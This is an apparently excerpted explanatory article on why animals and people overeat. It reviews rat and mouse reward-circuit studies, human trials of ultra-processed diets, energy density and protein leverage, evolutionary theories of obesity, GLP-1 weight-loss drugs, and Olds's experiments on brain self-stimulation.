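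Thresholds stayed stable in the chow-only and one-hour groups but rose steadily in the rats with extended access. The thresholds were still high two weeks after the rich food was removed. After rats stop taking cocaine, a similar rise lasts only about two days.

A second experiment tested whether the rats would eat under threat. New groups of rats had the same three diets for more than 40 days, then had 30 minutes a day with the rich food. Some learned that a light signalled electric shocks to the feet. When the light came on during a later meal, rats from the chow-only and one-hour groups ate less, but rats with a history of extended access ate as much as before. These rats had been eating less than the others even before the light came on, so their intake had less room to fall. Johnson and Kenny replied that the light also reduced meals of chow, which were smaller still.

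The obese rats also had fewer dopamine D2 receptors in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward and habit. Many people with drug addictions also have fewer of these receptors. When Johnson and Kenny used a virus to reduce the receptors in rats, the raised thresholds and the indifference to the light appeared after only 14 days of rich food. They concluded that obesity and drug addiction may share underlying mechanisms.

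The rats with fewer receptors ate no more and gained no more weight than untreated rats on the same diet, which limits what the loss of receptors can explain. Over those two weeks, a less responsive reward system made eating more compulsive but did not increase the total amount the rats ate.

Two addiction researchers at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse raised other objections at the time. They said that obesity and compulsive eating overlap only in part, since about 4% of Americans develop binge-eating disorder at some point, while 34% of adults were then obese. They also said that addiction doesn't remove the ability to choose. People addicted to heroin or crack cocaine often use less when the alternative, such as money, is large and predictable enough. Other critics add that nobody has identified the addictive substance in food. The experiment is good evidence that prolonged access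 to rich food can make rats less sensitive to a warning, but this is a narrower claim than saying food is addictive.

### Sugar after a full meal

Two groups described the brain circuits in more detail in 2025. In the first paper, *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025) found that POMC neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote fullness, also make a full mouse want sugar.

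Mice fasted overnight, ate chow for 90 minutes until they were full, and then had 30 minutes with either more chow or a high-sugar food. When offered chow, they ate only a little more, but when offered the sugary food, they ate about six times as many calories, according to Michigan Public's *Why there's always room for dessert, according to brain science* (2025). While the mice ate sugar, their POMC neurons released beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, in the brain's paraventricular thalamus.

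The researchers then silenced this pathway with light or a drug, and full mice ate less of the sugary food. BGR's *Scientists Figured Out Why We Always Crave Dessert, Even When We're Full* reports a 40% reduction, so other mechanisms must account for the rest of the eating. Blocking the opioid release had no effect in hungry mice (Max Planck Neuroscience's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain*).

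*Scientists discover surprising brain mechanism behind “dessert stomach”* (Dolan, 2025) describes further tests of the pathway. It became active the first time a mouse tasted sugar, so the response is at least partly innate. Switching it on while a mouse ate the less preferred of two flavours reversed the preference. But mice did not seek out a place where the researchers switched it on, so the pathway seems to promote an appetite for particular foods rather than pleasure in general. Silencing it had little effect on how much fatty food the mice ate. A sugar solution reduced activity in the same part of the thalamus in human volunteers as in mice.

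These mice still had a limit, since they were full by the ordinary standard and nearly stopped eating chow. Sugar was an exception, and fullness strengthened that exception, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's fixed bonus is the same in hungry and full animals. Henning Fenselau, who led the study, suggests that the exception evolved because sugar is rare in nature and provides quick energy. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment was also too short to show whether the circuit makes mice obese.

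### Rich food that loses its appeal

In the second study, *Changes in neurotensin signalling drive hedonic devaluation in obesity*, Gazit Shimoni, Tose and colleagues (2025) gave mice free access to both ordinary chow and chow with 60% fat. Over four weeks the mice grew fat and consistently preferred the fatty chow in their home cages. But in a test box with a cup of jelly, they ate less of it than lean mice did, even though it took no effort to reach.

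The researchers traced the change to a pathway from the nucleus accumbens to the ventral tegmental area, two regions of the brain's reward system. In mice on an ordinary diet, most of the recorded cells in the pathway fired faster when the animal ate jelly. In mice on the fatty diet, none fired significantly faster. Stimulating the pathway with light made lean mice eat more jelly, chocolate, peanut butter and butter, but not more chow or butter that the researchers had made bitter. The same stimulation did not make obese mice eat more of any food.

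Stimulation lost its effect because the pathway was short of neurotensin, a signalling molecule that helps it excite dopamine neurons. On the fatty diet, the gene for neurotensin was only about a third as active as normal in these cells, and they released less of it. Removing the gene from lean mice, or blocking neurotensin's receptor, also abolished the effect of stimulation. The mice fed the fatty diet began to regain their interest in rich food after two weeks or more back on ordinary chow.

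These mice became obese while their response to rich food was weakening, which complicates the idea that animals overeat because rich food becomes more and more rewarding. When the researchers used a virus to raise neurotensin production, the mice ate more jelly in the test box but gained less weight on the fatty diet. They also moved more and ate less of the fatty chow in their home cages, although the chow result comes from only five cages.

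It is still unclear why an animal would grow fat on food that appeals to it less. Gazit Shimoni and colleagues suggest that eating may have become a habit that no longer depends on how good the food is, that the mice may eat at different times of day, or that they may burn less energy because they move less. The mice's interest in jelly stayed low for a while even after the fatty chow was removed from their home cages, so jelly's comparing badly with that chow may not be the only reason they lost interest. Johnson and Kenny also found signs of weaker reward in rats, whose thresholds rose, but they thought the rats might eat more to make up for it.

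The two 2025 findings are compatible if they describe different stages. A strong response to sugar or fat may start the overeating in a lean animal, and habit, inactivity or a raised set point may then keep the weight on after the food has lost its appeal. Neither study followed the same animals through both stages. A third circuit may be involved. *Ventral pallidal GABAergic neurons control hedonic feeding and obesity* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that mice needed a group of neurons in the ventral pallidum, another reward region, to become obese on a rich diet.

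### Rats that stay lean

Averages hide large differences between animals. *Nesfatin-130-59 Injected Intracerebroventricularly Increases Anxiety, Depression-Like Behavior, and Anhedonia* reports that only about half of Sprague-Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain, become obese over ten weeks on a diet with 45% of its energy from fat. For their experiment, the researchers selected the rats that became obese.

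Researchers often sort rats into "obesity-prone" and "obesity-resistant" groups. In *Effects of gastrointestinal motility on obesity*, 100 rats ate the same high-fat diet for two weeks. The 33 that gained the most weight became the prone group, and the 33 that gained the least became the resistant group. Ranking rats by weight gain always produces both groups, so it doesn't show that there are two distinct types, and the differences may well be continuous. In other work, the groups also differed in behavior, with obesity-prone rats seeking tasty food in a way that more closely resembled drug seeking.

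Resistant rats show that unlimited rich food does not overcome every animal's limits, even within one strain. On a lifelong diet of chow, the difference between these rats and the others would have stayed largely hidden, as in the earlier example of two animals that eat identically until food becomes abundant. But laboratory rats have bred in cages for many generations, so the variation among them is weak evidence about what selection did or failed to do in their wild ancestors.

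## People eating ultra-processed food

A cafeteria diet differs from chow in fat, sugar, salt, texture and variety all at once, so the rat experiments can't show which of these matters most. Researchers have tried to separate them in human trials, most of which sort foods by degree of processing, using a classification called NOVA. Its fourth group, ultra-processed food, consists of industrial formulations of refined starches, oils, protein isolates and similar ingredients, usually with additives such as emulsifiers and flavourings. It includes soft drinks and confectionery, but also some wholegrain breads. Oosterlinck and Segers (2026), in *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, put its share of dietary energy in the United States and Britain at about 55 to 65%.

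### Twenty people on a hospital ward

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of such a diet. Ten men and ten women, aged 31 on average and slightly overweight, lived for 28 days on a ward of the US National Institutes of Health. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. Staff served three meals a day plus snacks, about twice what each person needed, told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked, and weighed the leftovers.

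The researchers matched the meals, as served, for calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fibre, and nearly matched them for protein. Participants still ate 508 kilocalories (kcal) a day more on the ultra-processed diet, about a fifth more than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the unprocessed diet. Less than half of each change was body fat, and some of the rest was probably water, since participants ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

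Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against the idea that people overeat ultra-processed food mainly because its taste is a supernormal stimulus. Ratings of hunger and fullness, adjusted for calories eaten, did not differ either. Satiation still ended meals on the ultra-processed diet, but after participants had eaten more calories.

The effect varied. Participants ate no more from the ultra-processed snack boxes than from the unprocessed ones. One day a week they stayed in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and ate a menu reserved for those days. On those days they ate almost as much on the unprocessed diet (2,627 kcal) as on the ultra-processed one (2,651 kcal). The particular foods must therefore matter, as well as whether they are ultra-processed.

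Intake on the ultra-processed diet also fell by about 25 kcal each day. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, extrapolate this decline and conclude that the gap between the diets would have almost closed after two more weeks. This may be too confident, because the gap still averaged 459 kcal in the second week and the decline might not have stayed linear. But we would expect a decline if people gradually learn how filling unfamiliar meals are, much as sham-fed rats learn that a meal will not fill them.

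### Later trials, including the null results

A Japanese trial found an even larger difference of 814 kcal a day, with 1.1 kg of weight gain in a week (O'Neill, 2026, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*). But it had only nine participants, all men, and according to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, they ate about 35 grams of fibre a day on one diet and 50 on the other.

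UPDATE, the longest of these feeding trials, gave a much milder result. Dicken and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, supplied 55 overweight or obese adults in England with two diets that met official British guidelines, each for eight weeks. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2025) reports that participants received about 4,000 kcal of food a day and could eat as much of it as they wanted. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

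So people can lose weight with unlimited access to ultra-processed food. Before the trial, these participants got about 67% of their energy from such food, and the ultra-processed diet raised this to about 91%. Joining the trial may have made them eat more carefully, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ultra-processing alone makes satiation fail.

Even the difference between the diets is open to doubt. According to Rutigliani and colleagues, it appeared only in the first eight-week period. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one, and participants found the minimally processed meals less appealing. If they ate less because they liked the food less, the trial is weak evidence about how well their satiation was working.

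The same review describes another 2025 trial, which put 43 young men on each diet for three weeks. Their recorded energy intake did not differ between the diets, yet they lost weight on the minimally processed one, so either the records were wrong or something other than intake changed.

*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested whether a period of eating ultra-processed food changes how much people eat afterwards. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 ate an ultra-processed diet and a non-ultra-processed diet for two weeks each, in amounts meant to keep their weight steady. After each diet, they ate from a buffet containing both kinds of food. The previous diet made no difference to how much they ate. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.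 The trial gives little evidence that two weeks of exposure changes how much people eat before they stop, but it can't rule out a change over years.

### Calories per gram

The NIH meals were matched for average energy density (calories per gram) only when drinks were counted. Ultra-processed food contains little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, and the weight of those drinks lowered the average for the ultra-processed meals. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed food 1.06. Drinks do little to make people feel full, so Hall and colleagues thought this difference probably contributed to the overeating.

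Hall then designed a second trial to test energy density separately from hyperpalatability, which researchers define by combinations of ingredients. A food counts as hyperpalatable if, for example, more than 20% of its calories come from fat and more than 20% from sugar. Fat with salt and starch with salt have similar thresholds. Participants ate each of four diets for a week. Hall, in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, gives their composition:

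| Diet | Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy from hyperpalatable food | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense and hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists the trial as completed in August 2025, with 66 people enrolled. The results here are interim and come from 18 participants, half the number then planned. Hall told CSPI, an American consumer group, that people had eaten about 1,000 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet. The slides also show smaller differences of about 630, 200 and 170 kcal, which add up to about 1,000.

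This pattern fits a series of steps down the table, in which the increase in energy density accounts for the 630 kcal. Of the three smaller gaps, only this one was clearly more than chance. If so, ultra-processing without high energy density added less than 200 kcal a day and perhaps nothing. Hyperpalatability also seems to have added little, but the test of it was weaker because the share of hyperpalatable food rose only from 56% to 74%, while energy density almost doubled.

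If the stomach's stretch signal alone ended a meal, people would take in twice the energy from food twice as energy-dense. Flynn, Hall and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, using 1,519 meals from the first NIH trial. Up to 1.41 kcal per gram, people ate about the same weight of food regardless of density, so each extra kcal per gram added about 469 kcal to the meal. Above that density, they ate smaller portions, and the calories in a meal fell slightly as density rose. The pattern was similar in 32,162 meals from British food diaries, with the change at 1.75 kcal per gram.

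Flynn and colleagues explain this with two signals. Volume limits meals of dilute food, while energy content limits meals of rich food, partly because people have learned from earlier meals how each food will make them feel. People may also deliberately limit how much rich food they eat because they worry about their weight.

This finding is consistent with the trial it came from, because people adjust to energy-dense food only after its density has already raised the calories in a meal. The unprocessed meals that people ate averaged 1.08 kcal per gram, well within the range where volume determines how much people eat. On Flynn's figures, raising the density to 1.41 adds about 155 kcal to a meal, and raising it further to 1.96 removes about 24. Over three meals, the net increase is about 390 kcal a day, compared with an observed difference of 330 kcal from solid food at meals.

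The turning point is also close to one estimate of the energy density of past diets. Oosterlinck and Segers cite an average of 1.35 kcal per gram for the Paleolithic diet, about 1.85 for the American diet of 1995 and 2 for ultra-processed food. At the Paleolithic average, volume would have been a reasonable guide to energy. These averages are rough, and early humans also ate energy-dense foods such as nuts and fatty meat, which may explain why a second signal exists.

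The weights of the meals give an idea of how much of the limit still worked. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average unprocessed meal in the first trial weighed 666 grams and contained 719 kcal. The same weight of ultra-processed food would have contained about 1,300 kcal, but the average ultra-processed meal weighed 424 grams and contained 830 kcal. By this measure, people corrected for about four-fifths of the difference in energy density. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation leaves out the drinks, which took up some room in the stomach.

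### Choosing the vegetables

Brunstrom and colleagues offer another explanation for the same trial. They argue that people ate so little on the unprocessed diet because they chose their food with some "nutritional intelligence". Participants filled up on fruit and vegetables and left an average of 370 kcal of denser food, such as pasta and steak, on the plate. Foods with less than 1 kcal per gram made up 52% of the weight they ate.

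The proposed reason is a need for vitamins and minerals. In the unprocessed diet, these came largely from bulky, low-calorie foods, so people had to give up some calories to get them. In the ultra-processed diet, fortified foods supplied micronutrients and calories together, and the richest sources of vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes. Brunstrom and colleagues call the trade-off "micronutrient deleveraging".

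They also found that people ate more when a meal's energy came about equally from carbohydrate and fat. They measured the balance with an index,

blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. An even split scores 1, and a 90:10 split scores 0.2. Ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82 and unprocessed ones 0.74. A statistical model using this index and the share of energy from low-density foods accounted for 88% of the difference in solid food between the diets.

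Choice may not deserve so much of the credit, because the unprocessed food that people ate had almost the same energy density as the food they were served (1.08 against 1.06 kcal per gram). They preferred some items to others, but their choices did not lower the energy density of their meals overall. They also ate 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad, which seems to reflect taste at least as much as a search for vitamins. Brunstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they did the analysis after the trial and did not test any mechanism.

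### Eating rate

Soft food takes less chewing, so people can swallow more of it before signals from the gut build up. In the first NIH trial, participants took in about 48 kcal a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 31 on the unprocessed one. Forde, Mars and de Graaf (2020), in *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, compared 327 foods and found that people consumed unprocessed food at an average of 35.5 kcal a minute, processed food at 53.7 and ultra-processed food at 69.4. The groups overlapped widely; for example, people drank fresh orange juice and whole milk, both unprocessed, at more than 230 kcal a minute.

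Two experiments varied texture directly. In one, 50 adults in Singapore ate four lunches, covering each combination of soft or hard texture and minimally processed or ultra-processed food. O’Neill reports that hard textures cut intake by 21 to 26%, and that texture mattered more than processing. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025), 41 people ate two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each. One diet consisted of foods that people eat quickly, and the other of foods that take longer to chew. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower diet.

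That is a large difference between two diets that NOVA would place in the same group. But body weight did not differ between them, although a gap of 369 kcal a day for two weeks amounts to more than half a kilogram of fat. The four-diet NIH trial also fits this explanation poorly. Eating quickly can delay satiation, but people can evidently overeat without eating faster, since the trial's interim results show a difference of about 1,000 kcal a day without a significant difference in eating rate.

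### Diluted protein

According to the protein leverage hypothesis, people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein, so they eat more when other ingredients dilute it. In the first NIH trial, protein made up 15.6% of the calories offered on the unprocessed diet and 14% on the ultra-processed one. To get 390 kcal of protein, someone would have to eat 2,500 kcal of the first diet or 2,786 kcal of the second. Participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, and all the extra calories they ate on the ultra-processed one came from carbohydrate and fat.

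The extra 286 kcal in this example is a little over half the observed difference. Hall and colleagues likewise calculated that protein leverage could explain at most about half of it, and only if it worked perfectly. They also wondered why people who were short of protein didn't choose the items with more of it.

Hägele, Herpich and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods*, tested the effect of raising the protein content of an ultra-processed diet. Twenty-one young adults spent 54 hours in a sealed room on each of two ultra-processed diets, one with 30% of its energy from protein and the other with 13%. On the high-protein diet, they ate 196 kcal a day less and burned 128 kcal a day more. They still took in 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% more on the lower-protein diet.

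If protein alone had determined when participants stopped eating, they would have eaten about 1,500 kcal a day of the high-protein food. They ate 3,225 kcal, with more than twice as much protein as on the other diet. Protein therefore seems to be one satiety signal among several rather than a target. This trial tested only an increase from a normal level, so it is still possible that people respond more strongly to too little protein than to too much.

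In the three days before each stay, participants ate diets with similar protein levels but less than 45% ultra-processed food. On these diets, high protein reduced intake by 367 kcal a day, nearly twice the reduction during the stays. Hägele and colleagues suggest that soft, dense food partly overrides the effect of protein, although the less processed high-protein diet also had more fibre.

### A small daily surplus

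The trials measured effects over days or weeks, but obesity develops over years. In *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (2011), Hall and other colleagues estimated that the average weight gain of American adults over recent decades required a surplus of only about 7 kcal a day, less than a bite of bread.

But cutting out that bite would not reverse the gain, because a heavier body uses more energy and people have to eat more just to stay at the higher weight. Hall and colleagues estimate this additional intake at about 220 kcal a day. Intake and expenditure have both risen by about that much, and the smaller figure is the gap between them at any one time.

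As a rule of thumb, each lasting increase of 24 kcal a day eventually adds about 1 kg, with half the gain in the first year and nearly all of it within three. A lasting increase of 220 kcal a day would therefore add about 9 kg, and one of 508 kcal about 21 kg. The result from the NIH ward is thus unlikely to describe what ultra-processed food does to most people permanently. Many people were already eating such food, and intake on the ward was falling.

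Under this rule, someone who always ate 500 kcal too much, and whose appetite didn't respond to their growing fat stores, would still stop gaining weight once their larger body burned the extra energy. A plateau in weight is therefore weaker evidence of a working limit on appetite than it looks, both in people and in cafeteria-fed rats. A surplus of only 7 kcal a day also doesn't prove that appetite is precise, because rising expenditure offsets some of the extra intake.

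People may also have gained a little weight because they move less. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky et al., 2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, farmers and office workers. People in richer societies burned more energy in total because they were bigger. Adjusted for body size, they burned slightly less, which explained only about a tenth of the difference in obesity. Greater food intake, which the researchers inferred rather than measured, probably explained most of the rest.

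The comparison makes it unlikely that appetite stayed the same while inactivity alone caused the weight gain. Effort may still have limited how much people ate, because the work of finding and preparing food can restrict intake even if it hardly changes the total energy people burn.

In the same comparison, populations that ate more ultra-processed food had more body fat. But a rising share of ultra-processed food in the diet can't by itself explain the increase in American obesity. Rutigliani and colleagues note that obesity rose from about 12% to almost 35% of the population between 1980 and 2016, while the ultra-processed share of the diet stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. Even with a steady share, people eat more ultra-processed food if they eat more in total, and the food within the category may also have changed.

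### Thrifty genes and a weakened upper limit

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel suggested that genes which now cause diabetes had once helped people survive famines, because a "thrifty" body stored energy efficiently in good times. Others extended the idea to obesity, arguing that evolution favoured getting fat whenever possible, but that food was rarely plentiful enough to allow it.

The biologist John Speakman (2008) objected to the theory in *Thrifty genes for obesity, an attractive but flawed idea*. He argued that if famines had strongly favoured thrifty genes for most of human history, nearly everyone would now carry them and become obese when food was plentiful, but many people do not become obese. He also argued that famines kill mainly small children and the old, often through disease, so a little extra fat would have made little difference to a young adult's survival. Andrew Prentice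 and colleagues replied in the same year that famine also lowers fertility, so women with larger fat stores might have had more children even if they were no more likely to survive.

In Speakman's alternative, the risk of starvation sets a lower limit on body weight and the risk of predation sets an upper one, because a fat animal is slower and easier to catch. About two million years ago, human ancestors became less vulnerable to predators as they began to use weapons and cooperate in groups, so selection no longer kept the upper limit low. Mutations that raised it did little harm and spread or vanished by chance, which is why the idea is called the "drifty gene" hypothesis.

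The idea that people have different upper limits on body weight more easily explains why people in the same town, with the same shops, differ so much in weight. Suppose one person's upper limit is 75 kg and another's is 110 kg. If food is so scarce that neither can exceed 65 kg, the difference in their limits doesn't show. When food becomes plentiful, one gains 10 kg and the other 45 kg before reaching their limits.

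Genetic evidence supports Speakman, though not decisively. Wang and Speakman (2016) examined 115 variants linked to body mass index and found signs of positive selection at nine, with selection favouring leanness at five of them. But selection spread thinly over many genes can be hard to detect, and one variant common among Samoans looks much like a thrifty gene. Minster and colleagues (2016) found that it substantially raises body mass index and shows signs of positive selection, although carriers have a lower risk of diabetes, the opposite of what Neel's theory would suggest.

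### Strengthening a satiety signal

Drugs that imitate GLP-1, one of the gut hormones that end a meal, provide a more direct test of whether satiation still works. The natural hormone lasts only a few minutes in the blood, whereas semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, lasts about a week and reaches brain areas that control appetite. Friedrichsen and colleagues (2021) gave 72 adults with obesity either semaglutide or a placebo for 20 weeks, then let them eat as much as they wanted at lunch. Those on semaglutide ate 35% fewer calories than those on the placebo and reported less hunger and fewer cravings.

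Over longer periods the effect on weight is large. In a trial of 1,961 adults by Wilding and colleagues (2021), people on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, and people on a placebo lost 2.4%. In a direct comparison by Aronne and colleagues (2025), people lost 20.2% in 72 weeks on tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, and 13.7% on semaglutide. In December 2025 the manufacturer Eli Lilly reported an average loss of 28.7% in 68 weeks at the highest dose of retatrutide, which acts on three hormone receptors.

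People on the drugs mostly seem to stop eating because they have had enough, rather than because they feel ill. Nausea is a common side effect, but Wharton and colleagues (2022) estimated from several semaglutide trials that nausea and other gut symptoms accounted for less than one percentage point of the weight loss. People stop without any change to the food on sale, which means that the pathways from satiety signal to stopping still work in most people with obesity.

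The drugs' effect doesn't show that these people had too little GLP-1 of their own, because a stronger signal could equally compensate for dense food, fast eating or a high upper limit. Mice without working GLP-1 neurons kept a normal weight on chow, as described earlier, so a shortage of this one signal need not cause obesity. The drugs also act far more strongly and steadily than the hormone released by a meal, so they may be adding a new limit as much as restoring an old one.

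People regain most of the weight they lost when they stop treatment. Wilding and colleagues (2022) followed 228 people for a year after they stopped taking semaglutide at the end of the 68-week trial. They had lost 17.3% of their weight and regained about two-thirds of that loss. In a trial by Aronne and colleagues (2024), everyone took tirzepatide for 36 weeks and lost 20.9% of their weight on average. Half were then switched to a placebo without knowing it and regained 14% over the next year, while those who stayed on tirzepatide lost a further 5.5%.

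The drive formula can reproduce this if the drug subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of each portion, the reverse of the bonus for tasty food. In the original example, the first portion was worth 27 and the second 9. A penalty of 10 changes these to 17 and −1, so the eater stops at a level of 7 instead of 10. The set point stays the same, so without the drug the second portion is worth eating again. If the drug had lowered the set point permanently, people would have kept the weight off after they stopped taking it.

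## Rats pressing a lever for electrical brain stimulation

Drugs such as semaglutide strengthen a signal that ends meals. Electrical brain stimulation provides a reward without food, so nothing reaches the stomach, gut or fat stores to trigger satiety signals.

The American psychologist James Olds discovered by accident, at McGill University in Montreal, that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. He was pressing a hand-held button to give the rat quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats control the current with a lever. The rats would keep pressing it just for a brief pulse to the septal area,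 a region of the forebrain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the effect as comparable to that of natural rewards. *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning* recounts that a Montreal newspaper announced the discovery might prove "the key to human behavior".

### Where the current was rewarding

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. Each press of a pedal delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. When the pedal delivered no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay under the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode was placed.

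| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

In an early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for current at 36 of these points, avoided it at 11 and showed no clear response at the other 29.

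To test whether the current was simply setting off a tic that made rats press fast, Olds also made hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They had evidently learned where the reward was and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to get brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to get a meal.

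### Pressing until exhaustion

Rats that could press for an hour a day usually pressed at a steady rate throughout, and did so for months. Olds then gave some rats access to the pedal for 24 or 48 hours. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then woke and resumed at the same rate.

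Electrodes in the forebrain gave a different result. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, and the same number of times when it had access all day. Olds regarded this as genuine satiation. Electrical stimulation therefore produces pressing without limit only at some sites in the brain.

Recordings from monkeys help explain why lever pressing can lack a limit. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that some of the hypothalamic neurons activated by rewarding stimulation also respond when a hungry monkey gets food. Food activates such neurons through the senses, and fullness can silence them, as it did the monkey neuron that Edmund Rolls recorded. An electrode activates them directly, and pressing the lever never makes the animal full, so nothing silences them.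 In the drive formula, the stimulation provides the bonus without changing the level.

The body's needs can still affect how rewarding the current is. At some sites in the posterior hypothalamus, Olds's rats pressed more when they were hungry. One rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus stopped pressing after castration, even for the strongest current tested, and resumed after testosterone injections. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when experimenters stimulated its hypothalamus also pressed at a high rate for the same stimulation. Eating can therefore make stimulation at some sites less rewarding, but pressing the lever doesn't have this effect because it doesn't relieve hunger.

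The leading theory of the time held that reward is only the reduction of a drive, and Olds thought his results refuted one implication of that theory. Keramati and Gutkin's formula belongs to the same tradition, and without an added bonus it can't explain why a well-fed rat would press the lever.

Rats prefer a certain strength of current to the strongest they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave them two levers that delivered the same brief stimulation, but one raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. By switching between the levers, the rats kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. This preference limits the strength of each dose but not the number of doses.

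### Whether rats starve themselves

In popular accounts of these experiments, the rat presses the lever until it starves. For example, a French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon describes a rat with electrodes in its septal area that stimulates itself continuously and no longer takes the time to eat. The sheet does not mention when food was available.

The usual source for the claim that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation is a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy. The rats could get food for only about an hour a day, and during that hour they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Six of the ten rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, largely ignored the food and starved. The other four kept their weight, as did every rat with an electrode in the septal area, the site named in the teaching sheet.

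Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had already tested the other arrangement in 1964, giving rats access to stimulation, food and water day and night. The rats pressed the lever a great deal, but they also ate, slept and maintained their weight. *Effects of heroin on lever pressing for intracranial self-stimulation, food and water* (Koob, Spector and Meyerhoff, 1975) describes a similar experiment with three levers that were always available. Heroin injections made eight rats press more for stimulation for several hours, but the rats pressed about as much as before for food and water.

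The feeding schedule matters partly because a rat with limited access to food can't make up lost eating time later. Suppose a rat needs 30 minutes a day to eat enough and spends 80% of its time at the stimulation lever. If the food and stimulation levers work for only one hour a day, it has 12 minutes left to eat and will slowly starve. If they work all day, it has almost five hours.

The schedule also makes the rat hungry, and hunger can make the stimulation more rewarding. *Curve-shift analysis of self-stimulation in food-restricted rats* (1995) found that chronic food restriction made weaker stimulation of the hypothalamus rewarding. A rat that misses a meal may therefore find the current more attractive the next day. Rats can also starve themselves without an electrode. In 1967 Routtenberg and a colleague described this in rats that had a running wheel and a restricted feeding schedule.

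Some researchers suspected that the current caused starvation by creating a false signal of fullness. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats. The rats went without water for 23.5 hours a day and then had 30 minutes to press for water or stimulation. Later they faced the same choice with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept pressing for both.

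The researchers recorded when each rat stimulated itself, then switched off the stimulation lever and replayed the same pattern of current into the rat's brain while it could work for food or water. If the current had made the rats feel full or less thirsty, they should have eaten and drunk less, but they did not. The current stopped them from eating only when they had to choose between pressing for stimulation and pressing for food. This fits the rats' persistence at the stimulation lever, because a current that signalled fullness should also have become less appealing after enough presses.

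All eight rats that neglected food and water had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus, or in a midbrain area where its fibres converge. They had also pressed faster for stimulation than the other rats before the tests began. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the stimulation was more rewarding than food or water, although they could not separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's location.

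The drive formula shows how a need could interrupt a reward that never satiates. Suppose a burst of stimulation is always worth 20. The eater from the earlier example starts at level 4, where a portion of food is worth 27, so it eats first. At level 7 the next portion is worth only 9, so it goes to the lever. Its level falls as it uses up energy, and below about 5.2 food is again worth more than 20, so it goes back to eating before it starves. It would always choose the lever only if a burst were worth more than 51, the value of a portion at level zero.

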